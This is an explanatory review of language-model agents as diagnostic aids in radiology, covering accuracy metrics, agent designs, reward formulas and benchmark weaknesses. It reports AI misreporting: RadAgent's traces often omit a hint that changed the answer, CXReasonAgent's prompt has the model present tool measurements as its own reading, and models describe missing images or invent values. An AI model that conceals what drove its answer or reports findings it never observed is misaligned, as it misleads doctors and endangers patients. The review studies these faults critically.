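# Language-model agents as diagnostic aids in medical imaging: safety, reliability and the limits of benchmarks

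## What an imaging agent is and how diagnostic accuracy is counted

An imaging agent is a computer system that answers a diagnostic question about a medical scan by running other software and combining the results. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The software the agent runs may outline an organ, measure a lump, fetch last year's scan or look up a guideline. Most of these systems are still research prototypes. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents of every kind and found that most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, stored patient data and small expert evaluations.

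### From request to treatment decision

A scan starts when the doctor treating the patient sends the radiology department a request naming the examination and the question it should answer. The department checks that the examination can answer that question, then chooses which part of the body to cover, how much radiation to use, and whether to inject contrast, a fluid that makes vessels and organs stand out. An X-ray produces one or two flat pictures. Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produce a stack of cross-sections, often hundreds, that together make up a volume.

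A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images, examines them, compares them with any older ones, and writes a report. The "findings" section records what is visible, organ by organ, and the "impression" explains what it means for the patient. *All About Your Radiology Report* (2024), published on RadiologyInfo.org, a patient site run by two American radiology societies, gives sample passages for a 64-year-old woman with a history of breast cancer and new abdominal pain. The findings include spots in both kidneys, each under a centimetre across and too small to characterise. The impression is that the spots are probably harmless cysts that need no further work-up, and that nothing on the scan explains the pain.

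The radiologist signs the report and sends it to the treating doctor, who considers it alongside the physical examination and blood tests before deciding whether to treat, take a biopsy, scan again or do nothing. So a mistake in the report usually affects the patient through the decision of the treating doctor, who may not look at the images.

Imaging requests often contain little clinical information. People who report scans work in "a state of relative information starvation", according to *Association between radiological CDSS availability and quality of imaging referrals* (2026), and lose time searching for patient files or phoning the referring doctor. Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, cite an Italian emergency department where reviewers could judge the appropriateness of 2,498 requests for a head CT but not of another 410, which contained too little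 clinical information. Software that receives only the images also lacks this information, and part of the case for agents is that they can retrieve it from the patient's record.

### Models, tools and traces

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly, and then tune it to follow instructions. A vision-language model also accepts images, so a user can give it an X-ray and ask what is wrong. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses "LLM" for both. Neither can open a hospital's image archive on its own. *Agentic systems in radiology* (Tzanis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main limit of conventional language models as their inability to independently interact with outside systems, retrieve data or execute code.

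A tool is any program the agent can call. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) sorts tools by purpose. Some retrieve information, such as a patient's earlier reports or the text of a guideline. Others do work that language models do badly, such as arithmetic or segmentation (marking the exact pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour so that software can compute its size). Still others take actions in the hospital, such as flagging an urgent case or booking an appointment.

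To make a tool call, the language model writes a short structured message with the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a segmentation program and a scan number. Surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model processes next. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness matters for safety because it holds the permissions and the logs, and because only it can carry out an action, whatever the model requests.

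An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a sequence of steps, including tool calls, to complete a task. It usually works in a loop. The model selects the next step, makes a call, reads the result and repeats until it reaches the goal, hits a critical error or uses up its budget. The trace is the record of steps, calls and tool outputs for one case.

Bluethgen and colleagues describe an example with a chest X-ray. When a radiologist opens the study, the agent retrieves the patient's earlier X-rays from the archive and passes the old and new images to a model specialised in chest X-rays. It then fetches a report template, fills it with the model's findings and places a draft in the reporting system for the radiologist to check. If the draft mentions a collapsed lung, the radiologist can check the trace to see whether the X-ray model returned that finding or the language model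 added it while writing. The logged tool outputs record what the tools returned, but the reasoning between the calls deserves less trust because it is also generated text and can be wrong in the same ways as the draft.

### Detectors, one-pass models and agents

Take a chest CT that shows a lung nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer or an old scar.

A single-purpose nodule detector takes a scan and returns a location and a score, such as 0.83. It detects only nodules, so if the same scan shows a broken rib, the output does not include it. The detector also cannot compare the nodule with last year's scan or write a report.

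A vision-language model that answers in one pass takes images and a question and returns a paragraph of text. It can use only what it received at the start, which for CT is often less than the whole scan. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that most current models work from selected two-dimensional images, compressed versions of the volume or text derived from reports. If a nodule lies on a slice that nobody selected, the model can mention it only by luck. Ye and colleagues add that a fluent report does not by itself show that the model read the image faithfully.

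An agent with the same scan might call a nodule detector, pass the location to a segmentation tool to get a diameter, fetch last year's CT, measure the nodule there, and look up what the guideline recommends for that amount of growth. It might instead skip the old scan and answer directly. The agent chooses the order of steps, which can differ from one patient to the next. Agents can use detectors and vision-language models as tools, so they can inherit those tools' mistakes and add their own, such as calling the wrong tool or misreading a correct output.

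The literature does not agree on what counts as an agent. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it has any one of four properties: steps whose results affect later steps, calls to outside tools, memory across steps, or several modules that divide the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. It requires a system to pursue a goal through planning, memory, selection of tools or actions, evaluation of intermediate results and adaptation to them. Under this definition, tools, several agents or a multi-step pipeline are not enough. Salehi and colleagues use "agentic" only for several language-model agents working together. Some researchers apply the label to systems that meet none of these definitions. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology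 workflow*, cite a neuroradiology review in which about 30% of the papers screened turned out to describe conventional deep learning.

Fan and colleagues do not count every autonomous system as a contemporary agent. They exclude one that detects diabetic eye disease in primary care because its designers fixed both the objective and the path to it in advance.

When judging the safety of any of these systems, it helps to know whether a programmer or the model sets the order of the steps. Testers can list and try every route a case may take if a programmer set the order in advance, but if the model sets it case by case, some patients will go down a route that no tester has seen.

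One reason people want agents in radiology is workload. Yi and colleagues write that imaging volumes keep rising while staffing does not, and Carriero and colleagues cite one institution where the number of CT and MRI images each radiologist had to read rose from 2.9 to 16.1 per minute between 1999 and 2010. *RadAgent* (2026), which presents an agent for chest CT, gives two more reasons. A person can inspect the agent's intermediate steps, and the agent can combine a general-purpose system with specialised diagnostic models. Carriero and colleagues caution that AI also creates new work in checking and integration, and does not necessarily reduce workload.

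### Counting right and wrong answers

Scorers compare a diagnostic system's answers with those of a reference standard, which they treat as correct. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a common definition of this standard in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007): the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, applied without regard to the result of the test under study. In imaging, the method may be a biopsy, follow-up or an expert panel's judgment.

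Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, 100 of them (10%) have the disease, and the system correctly classifies 90% of the patients with the disease and 90% of those without it.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags disease | 90 true positives | 90 false positives | 180 |
| System clears the patient | 10 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

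Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the system flags, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, here 810 of 900. Both are calculated from the columns of the table, which group patients by whether they have the disease. A doctor with a new result does not know which group the patient is in, and so needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 90 of 180, or 50%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have it, here 810 of 820, or about 98.8%.

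People often find the 50% hard to believe of a system that is "90% accurate". It comes from the size of the groups. There are nine healthy patients for every diseased one, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces as many flags as a 90% success rate among the diseased. With $p$ for the share of patients who have the disease,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5,$$

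and the presence of $p$ means that the same system has a different predictive value wherever the disease is rarer or more common. The flag is still informative, since it raises a patient's chance of disease from 10% to 50%. That may be a good reason for a second look and a poor one for surgery.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 900 of 1,000 in this table. A program that cleared every patient without looking at the scans would also be right 900 times, but it would miss everyone who has the condition. For this reason, *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, 2025) advises against relying on accuracy alone when one group is much larger than the other.

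The percentages are also estimates. With 100 diseased patients in the study, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. With 900 healthy patients, the interval for specificity is narrower, from about 88% to 92%. Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity, so a large study that includes few of them can still give an imprecise estimate of how often disease is missed.

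Many detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a hospital has to run the system at a single threshold, and Kocak and colleagues point out that the AUC does not describe performance at any particular threshold.

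The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can make a model look better than it is when a disease is rare. For example, a model can have an AUC of 0.95 in a population where 5% have the disease, while the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, is only 0.58. An agent that answers in words has just one sensitivity and one specificity, so neither curve can be drawn unless it also states a probability. Calibration measures how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

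These measures depend on a sound reference standard. Where none exists, the FDA advises against using the terms sensitivity and specificity, because the same calculations then measure only agreement with another method: "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." This problem applies to a study that scores an agent against old radiology reports, unless biopsies or follow-up have confirmed those reports. The score measures how often the agent matches the radiologist, including when the radiologist was wrong.

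### How a wrong answer harms a patient

The ten false negatives are missed findings. Those patients may go home untreated, and doctors may not look again because the report was clear. The 90 false positives are reported findings that aren't there, which can lead to anything from a week of worry to extra radiation or a biopsy of healthy tissue.

Systems that write prose can make both errors in one report, along with others that the table has no cell for. Salehi and colleagues list acute disease described as chronic, structures put in the wrong place, and a 4.1 cm lesion reported as 3.2 cm. A report that gives the wrong size for a real tumour still counts as a true positive.

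The remaining danger is misplaced trust, where a radiologist or treating doctor accepts a wrong output that they would have caught had they read the scan unaided. The table does not measure this either, because it scores the system with no doctor present. Salehi and colleagues warn of confident, incorrect reports that only expert review can tell from accurate ones. Agents add to what must be reviewed. Kantor notes that one output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of model runs whose content the user often never sees. A doctor can use the trace to check the output, but reading it takes time, and Yi and colleagues say a radiologist in a busy practice may produce more than 100 reports in a shift.

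## How the agents are built and what each design choice changes

The agents in the research literature run much the same loop. They differ in whether the language model receives the image, how it becomes good at using its tools, and what determines whether a measurement applies to a given scan.

### The loop

Most of these agents follow a pattern known as ReAct ("reason and act"), in which the model writes a short passage of reasoning before each tool call. *EviAgent* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chest X-ray reports. The model first writes a rough plan, such as running a disease classifier and then locating whatever it flags. It then calls the classifier, and if the output includes atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), it adds a step to find the collapsed area and calls a second tool to draw a box around it. After at most ten rounds, the model reduces the record to the usable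 results and writes the report from those.

The revising step is most useful when a tool fails. In one trace from *RadAgent*, the chest CT agent queried a model that reads whole scans about catheters and implants. The model returned a request for the scan instead of an answer. The agent then extracted five slices and sent the question to a model that reads single slices, whose output listed several catheters, a surgical clip and a possible pacemaker lead. A fixed script could switch models this way only if its programmer had foreseen the failure.

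The loop does not guarantee that the final report will be specific. In another trace, the report states that "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present". This repeats the wording of the agent's checklist without identifying which device the patient has.

### Whether the language model sees the image

*CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) describes a chest X-ray agent whose language model never receives the X-ray. The model identifies which of 12 tasks the user's question concerns. A fixed program then measures the image, applies a clinical criterion, and returns the measurement, the criterion and the conclusion. The model turns these into a reply and, if the user asks, supplies a copy of the X-ray with the measurement drawn on it.

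The 12 tasks are questions that geometric measurements can answer, such as how large the heart is, where the windpipe is, or whether the patient breathed in far enough. The same image always yields the same measurement. A manual review supported the program's output in 1,198 of 1,200 cases. Pneumonia is not among the tasks, so the agent declines questions about it.

Lee and colleagues tested the agent on 1,946 scripted conversations about 504 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one Boston hospital. Their main score, "faithfulness", is the share of replies that match the measuring program's output. With Gemini 3 Flash as its language model, the agent scored 99.7%. The same model scored 43.1% when it interpreted the X-rays itself.

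This gap reflects how often the answers agree with the program's output, not how accurate the diagnoses are. If the program counts nine ribs and the vision-language model counts ten, the scoring marks the model wrong even if ten is correct. Most of the gap comes from access to the program's output, because Gemini scored 93.2% when Lee and colleagues gave it all the measurements at once and skipped the agent's planning. The planning helped more over whole conversations, raising the share with no failed reply from 65.8% to 90.5%.

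Keeping the image from the model removes one source of invented findings, but not all. In one conversation, the user asked for a number, but the model fetched an annotated picture and then made up a value and its units. Without the image, the model also has nothing to check a measurement against. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may pass on wrong tool output and that nobody has established whether it can detect such errors.

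A model that is given the image could detect that a tool has outlined the wrong structure, and it can answer questions that no tool covers. But it can also replace a correct measurement with a guess. *X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a frequent fault of earlier medical agents, which call a tool and then ignore or misread its output.

RadAgent falls between these designs. Its central model handles only text and passes the scan's file location to tools, but some of those tools are vision-language models that reply in prose. The central model gets all its information about the scan from these tools, and the vision-language models can themselves report findings that are not in the scan.

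### Prompting or training

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) connected existing chest X-ray tools to a general-purpose model without further training. A prompted agent like this depends on written instructions and on what the model already knows. *MedRAX* also introduced ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, which several later projects have used to compare agents.

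*RadAgents* (2026), which is unrelated to RadAgent, uses much more structured prompts. Five agents follow a review scheme that radiologists learn in training: airway, breathing, circulation, diaphragm, everything else. A sixth agent sends each question to the relevant agents, and a seventh combines their answers and resolves conflicting tool outputs. Their tools include a program that outlines up to 157 anatomical structures, a model that draws a box around a named finding, a disease classifier, two question-answering models, a report generator and measurement scripts.

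Each specialist's prompt also contains step-by-step procedures. To check the angle at which the windpipe divides, for example, the agent outlines the branching, finds the point where the windpipe splits, measures the angle between the two branches and compares it with a normal range of 40 to 80 degrees. If a step fails, the agent can plan another approach.

*RadAgent* argues that a model that is only prompted may lack the medical knowledge to plan an examination or the skill to use complicated tools. Its developers therefore trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

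The agent starts from a draft report by CT-Chat, an existing vision-language model for chest CT. It then works through a nine-item checklist that runs from the airways to implanted devices. Its ten tools are the draft writer, a version of CT-Chat that answers questions about the whole scan, a model that answers questions about single slices, a classifier for 18 abnormalities, two segmentation programs, three ways of selecting slices, and a contrast adjuster. Training repeats the following cycle:

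1. The agent reports on the same scan eight times. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the eight traces and reports differ.
2. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$.
3. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the others for that scan: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

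With six scans in each update and 150 updates, this comes to 7,200 attempts.

The largest part of the reward is the quality of the report, judged against the radiologist's report on the same scan. It uses the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity and is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{PPV} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

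One F1 score covers the 18 abnormalities on the classifier's list. For the other, a separate language model lists every abnormal finding in both reports and matches them, giving half credit for the right finding in the wrong place. $R_{\text{quality}}$ is the sum of the two scores and ranges from 0 to 2.

The rest of the reward concerns tool use. $R_{\text{succ}}$ is the share of calls that ran without error, $R_{\text{div}}$ the share of available tools that the agent used at least once, and $R_{\text{coh}}$ the share of calls whose output fed the report or a later call. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of how well the agent kept to the checklist and how sensible its sequence of calls was. For the first 90 updates the reward is

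$$R_{\text{early}} = R_{\text{quality}} + 0.5R_{\text{div}} + 0.5R_{\text{coh}} + 0.1R_{\text{succ}}$$

and after that it is

$$R_{\text{late}} = R_{\text{quality}} + 0.2R_{\text{div}} + 0.2R_{\text{coh}} + 0.1R_{\text{succ}} + 0.2R_{\text{judge}}.$$

The weights change which behaviour scores higher. For example, one attempt might have a report quality of 0.8 and use three of the ten tools, while an otherwise identical attempt has a quality of 0.6 and uses eight. Under the early formula, the second attempt scores higher, by 1.00 to 0.95, so the model learns to try tools even when the report is somewhat worse. Under the late formula, the first scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.76.

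The developers also tried two simpler schedules. Without the judge, the model stopped following the checklist and made less coherent calls. With the judge present from the start, it kept to the checklist but wrote worse reports, because the judge penalised early experiments.

After training, the agent mostly followed a narrow routine of getting the draft, running the classifier and then asking CT-Chat a series of questions. CT-Chat therefore does much of the checking on a draft it wrote itself, and a weakness in it could affect both the draft and the checks. The policy is also fitted to the tools it was trained with. *RadAgent* acknowledges that the policy may become less suitable as the toolbox changes and would then need retraining.

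X-Ragent's developers trained their agent too, but with a different rule about credit. They first had an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model imitate 7,715 worked examples, and then used GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{acc}}\,(1 + 0.5R_{\text{CXR}} - 0.05R_{\text{tool}}).$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{CXR}}$ rewards a correct reading of any valid measurement, $R_{\text{tool}}$ counts optional tool calls, and $R_{\text{format}}$ subtracts a point for malformed output. Because $R_{\text{acc}}$ multiplies the bracket, the agent gets no reward for tool use when its answer is wrong, whereas RadAgent's reward gives credit for tool use however bad the report is. When Wang and colleagues added the terms without the multiplication, accuracy on ChestAgentBench fell from 71.7% to 69.8%.

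*PASS* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model that writes the answer unchanged and trains a separate small network to pick the tools. The network attaches a probability to every pick, which an auditor can read afterwards. This probability measures how strongly the network favoured a tool, not how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

### Who decides when a measurement is valid

Doctors often judge heart size on a chest X-ray by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives a normal range of 0.42 to 0.50. Suppose a tool measures a heart 15.6 cm wide in a chest 28.0 cm wide:

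$$\frac{15.6}{28.0} = 0.557$$

The ratio rounds to 0.56, which is above the limit, and an agent that stops here will report an enlarged heart.

The limit assumes a back-to-front film, in which the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand often have a front-to-back film instead, taken in bed with a portable machine. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* explains that the heart is then farther from the detector and casts a wider shadow. If the shadow widened by about 11% relative to the chest, a heart 14.0 cm wide, with a ratio of exactly 0.50, would measure 15.6 cm.

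For this reason, *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction*, which used portable films, treated the cardiothoracic ratio as one input to a statistical model, not as a diagnosis. The ratio can be an unreliable measure of heart size even on a good film. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* compared it with MRI and found that values from 0.45 to 0.55 were unreliable.

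The agents handle this case differently. CXReasonAgent's program uses a limit of 0.50 for back-to-front films and 0.55 for front-to-back ones, so it classifies this heart as enlarged on either film. In a chest 28.0 cm wide, the higher limit is 15.4 cm, which this heart exceeds by only two millimetres. RadAgents stores the film's direction in a memory that all its agents share. One of its recipes compares the ratio with a limit specific to that direction, but another applies 0.5 regardless of direction.

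In X-Ragent, a program decides whether the language model receives measurements of the heart and lungs. In the first stage, the model looks at the X-ray, writes a first impression and may request up to five optional steps, such as enlarging a region or looking up how a disease usually appears. Separately, the program checks that the X-ray was taken from back to front and that the outlines of the heart and lungs are good enough to measure. In the second stage, the model receives the results it requested, along with the measurements if both checks passed, and gives its answer. If the X-ray was taken from front to back, the model does not receive the ratio of 0.557, which is treated as unavailable, not as normal.

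On ChestAgentBench, the checks withheld measurements for 31% of the inputs. One withheld ratio was 1.79, which would mean the heart was wider than the chest. In another case, when Wang and colleagues gave the model an invalid comparison of the two lungs instead of withholding it, the model's answer changed from correct to wrong.

Accuracy rose only slightly with the checks, from 71.44% to 71.68%. The agent got 17 questions right only with the checks and 11 right only without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benchmark is a weak test of the checks, though, because they can matter only when an answer depends on one of three measurements.

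There is some evidence against leaving the choice to the model. When Wang and colleagues left the model to request the measurements itself, accuracy was 71.0%, close to the 70.8% it reached with no measurements. They suggest that the model tends not to request them. A fixed check can also fail, because the program that sorts films by direction can mislabel one.

### The reported gains and where the images came from

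ChestAgentBench draws on Eurorad, an online archive of teaching cases, so its images come from many hospitals. The other test sets vary.

| System | Test set | Baseline | Agent's result | Images from other hospitals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedRAX, by Fallahpour and colleagues | ChestAgentBench | GPT-4o alone, 56.4% correct | 63.1% | Yes, teaching cases |
| *RadAgents* | ChestAgentBench | Same model as one agent without recipes, 61.3% | 73.6% | Yes, teaching cases |
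| X-Ragent, by Wang and colleagues | ChestAgentBench | MedRAX, 63.1% | 71.7% | Yes, teaching cases |
| *RadAgent* | CT-RATE, chest CT from one centre | CT-Chat | Average F1 over 18 abnormalities up 5.8 points | Not in CT-RATE; it also beat CT-Chat on 3,632 scans from Duke University |
| CXReasonAgent, by Lee and colleagues | Conversations about MIMIC-CXR films | Gemini 3 Flash reading the film, 43.1% match with the measuring program | 99.7% | No |

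*RadAgent* also reports a relative gain of 35.4%. Together with the absolute gain, this implies that the average F1 score rose from about 16 to about 22 out of 100, so the agent improved on a weak baseline and is still far from reliable. On the outside scans from Duke, the agent had a lower F1 pooled over all findings than CT-Chat before training and a higher one afterward.

Training, rather than tools, accounts for about three-quarters of X-Ragent's improvement on ChestAgentBench. Its underlying model scored 55.1% before training. The trained version scored 67.4% with its tools switched off, already higher than MedRAX, and 71.7% with them on. Wang and colleagues do not compare X-Ragent with RadAgents, which scored higher on the same questions with a model of the same size.

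In RadAgents, more than half of the gain over the single agent came from looking up similar past X-rays. Without that step, the seven agents scored 66.9%.

EviAgent shows how much an agent's performance can depend on where the images come from. Qi and colleagues did not train the central model, but their classifier had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the agent looks up example reports from the same collection. On MIMIC-CXR test images, the agent raised a score for agreement with the radiologist's findings from 26.1 to 43.6. The gains were much smaller on two collections from other hospitals, from 27.3 to 30.4 and from 46.5 to 52.2.

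### What a trace can show

If an agent reports an enlarged heart, its trace can show which program measured the heart, what width it returned and which limit it applied. With a one-pass model, the radiologist can only read the X-ray again. CXReasonAgent can also draw the heart's width in red and the lungs' width in blue on the X-ray, so a radiologist can quickly see whether the red line starts at the edge of the heart. When an answer is wrong, engineers can use the trace to find the step that failed.

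A hospital can also test each part of an agent separately if the agent is built from separate parts. For example, it can run the heart-measuring routine by itself on a few hundred of its own films and compare the widths with measurements made by hand. It cannot do this with a single network that writes a report directly from the image.

Separate parts are also easier to replace. EviAgent's users can add a tool by editing a configuration file, and RadAgents keeps its plans, recipes and tools apart so that developers can change one without rewriting the others. *RadAgent* suggests that developers could turn a learned routine into a fixed sequence, which may suit regulators who need a system's behaviour to stay stable. These are substantial advantages over a one-pass model, although sound parts can still combine badly and a trained agent may need retraining when its tools change.

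The main objection is that a step can appear in the trace without having affected the answer. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), which examines vision-language models that crop and enlarge images, separates three routes to an answer, all of which leave traces that look the same. The model may answer from the original image and ignore the tool's output, or it may use that output. Calling the tool may also shift the answer regardless of the output, as when zooming in on a suspicious spot makes the model more confident in its first guess.

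*RadAgent* tests how a hint in the request affects the agent's findings. The test ran each of 1,000 scans twice, with a hint about one abnormality added to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". The hint was correct in one run and false in the other. Among findings that the agent got right without a hint, it stayed right after a false hint 83.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat.

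*RadAgent* then examined the cases where a hint had changed the agent's answer to the hinted one. The agent's record acknowledged the hint in 37.0% of these cases. In the other 63%, a doctor reading the record would find no sign of what had changed the answer. The paper treats 37.0% as an upper limit because the language model that labelled the records makes mistakes.

CT-Chat scored 0.0% on the same measure, but the comparison is not very informative because CT-Chat writes only a report and has no working record in which to mention a hint. The test also covers only one kind of hidden influence and does not establish whether the tool outputs in the trace caused the findings the agent reached without a hint.

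To test whether an agent's answer depends on a tool's output, an experimenter has to change the output and see whether the answer changes. The result can depend on how the output is changed. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) first hid the image region that a tool had selected, but the score did not drop because the tool selected another region. It then intervened on the region that the agent had adopted as evidence and concluded that this region did affect the decision. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that agents with a corrupted tool did worse than agents with no tool, so tool outputs can change answers, including for the worse.

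How much the intermediate steps affect a model's answer seems to depend on what else the model can use. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited language models' intermediate steps on tasks outside medicine, and the models' response depended partly on whether they could also get the answer from the original input. This favours designs like CXReasonAgent's, where the model doesn't see the image and the measurement is its only information about the patient's film. In X-Ragent the model sees the film in both stages and does well without tools, so a tool call in its trace is weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.

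Even when the trace is accurate, the reply a doctor reads can misdescribe how the agent reached its answer. CXReasonAgent's prompt instructs the model to write as if it had viewed the X-ray and made the measurements itself, and not to mention that the information came from elsewhere. A doctor who sees only the reply would not learn that the language model never received the X-ray.

A hospital can run a simple version of the substitution test on the heart example by changing the returned width from 15.6 cm to 12.6 cm, which gives a ratio of 0.45, and rerunning the final step with everything else unchanged. If the agent still reports an enlarged heart, the measurement in its trace did not decide the answer.

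## What a benchmark score does and does not show

Changing one tool's output, as in the heart example, tests one step on one patient. To compare whole systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The agents in the previous section scored between 63% and 74% on one such benchmark, ChestAgentBench.

A system can score well on a benchmark without reading the X-ray well, or at all. Anyone judging a score can check whether the questions need the images, which cases the test contains, where the answer key came from and who ran the test. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models that answer in one pass. It is relevant to agents because many agents call such models as tools, and because agent developers use the same kinds of benchmark.

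### Removing the image

The simplest way to check whether a benchmark score depends on the images is to ask the same questions without them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) did this with four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. The prompts were left unchanged, so the models were not told that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top.

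MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, shows how the calculation works. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 456 questions, or 43.8%, without them:

$$\frac{43.8}{61.5} = 71\%$$

Some of this is luck. Picking at random among five options gives 20%, which is already a third of 61.5%. Subtracting 20 points from both figures leaves

$$\frac{43.8 - 20}{61.5 - 20} = 57\%,$$

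so GPT-5.1 could reach more than half of its above-chance performance from the text alone. Gemini 3 Pro depended more on the images. It answered 335 of the same questions without them, or 32%, against 68.8% with them. That sits awkwardly with the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded what the images added.

A model can answer medical imaging benchmark questions correctly without interpreting the image. The wording may reveal the answer, or the correct option may be the most common disease. Public benchmarks also end up in the web text that developers use for training. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when it was given no images.

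Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model can score using such patterns alone. They trained a small text-only model, with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. The model never received an X-ray, but on held-out test questions it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-rays supposedly showed.

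This result means that a system can top ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray. The small model had the large advantage of training on 100,000 questions in the same style, so its score does not show that text is a better guide to disease than an X-ray.

Benchmark builders already try to remove such questions, often by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess, but this may catch too few. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 that instruction, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse when guessing in 23 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses cues that it does not use when it knows it is guessing, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. The guessing prompt also differed from the other prompt by asking the model to write down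 its reason.

Answering without an image is dangerous outside a test, because if an upload fails in a hospital, the resulting report may look like any other. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 returned a normal report with the usual "findings" and "impression" sections. Gemini 3 Pro, asked 200 times about each of five kinds of missing medical image, more often diagnosed disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

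### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a repair called B-Clean, which works on any existing benchmark:

1. Ask every model in the comparison all the questions without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Score the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

An optional step removes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark's patterns. Even without that step, the method discarded about three-quarters of each benchmark.

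| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

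Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, and the other two models changed places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro.

The cleaned scores are too low to be used as estimates of ability, because the method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models each picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on about $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those even if every one needed the image. The remaining questions are also more likely to be ones where a model's first guess is wrong. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is worse than picking at random. Asadi and colleagues recommend the method only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

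### Clues in the answer options

Benchmarks that look alike can differ in how much scores on them depend on the images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of questions associated with the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's score dropped from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones.

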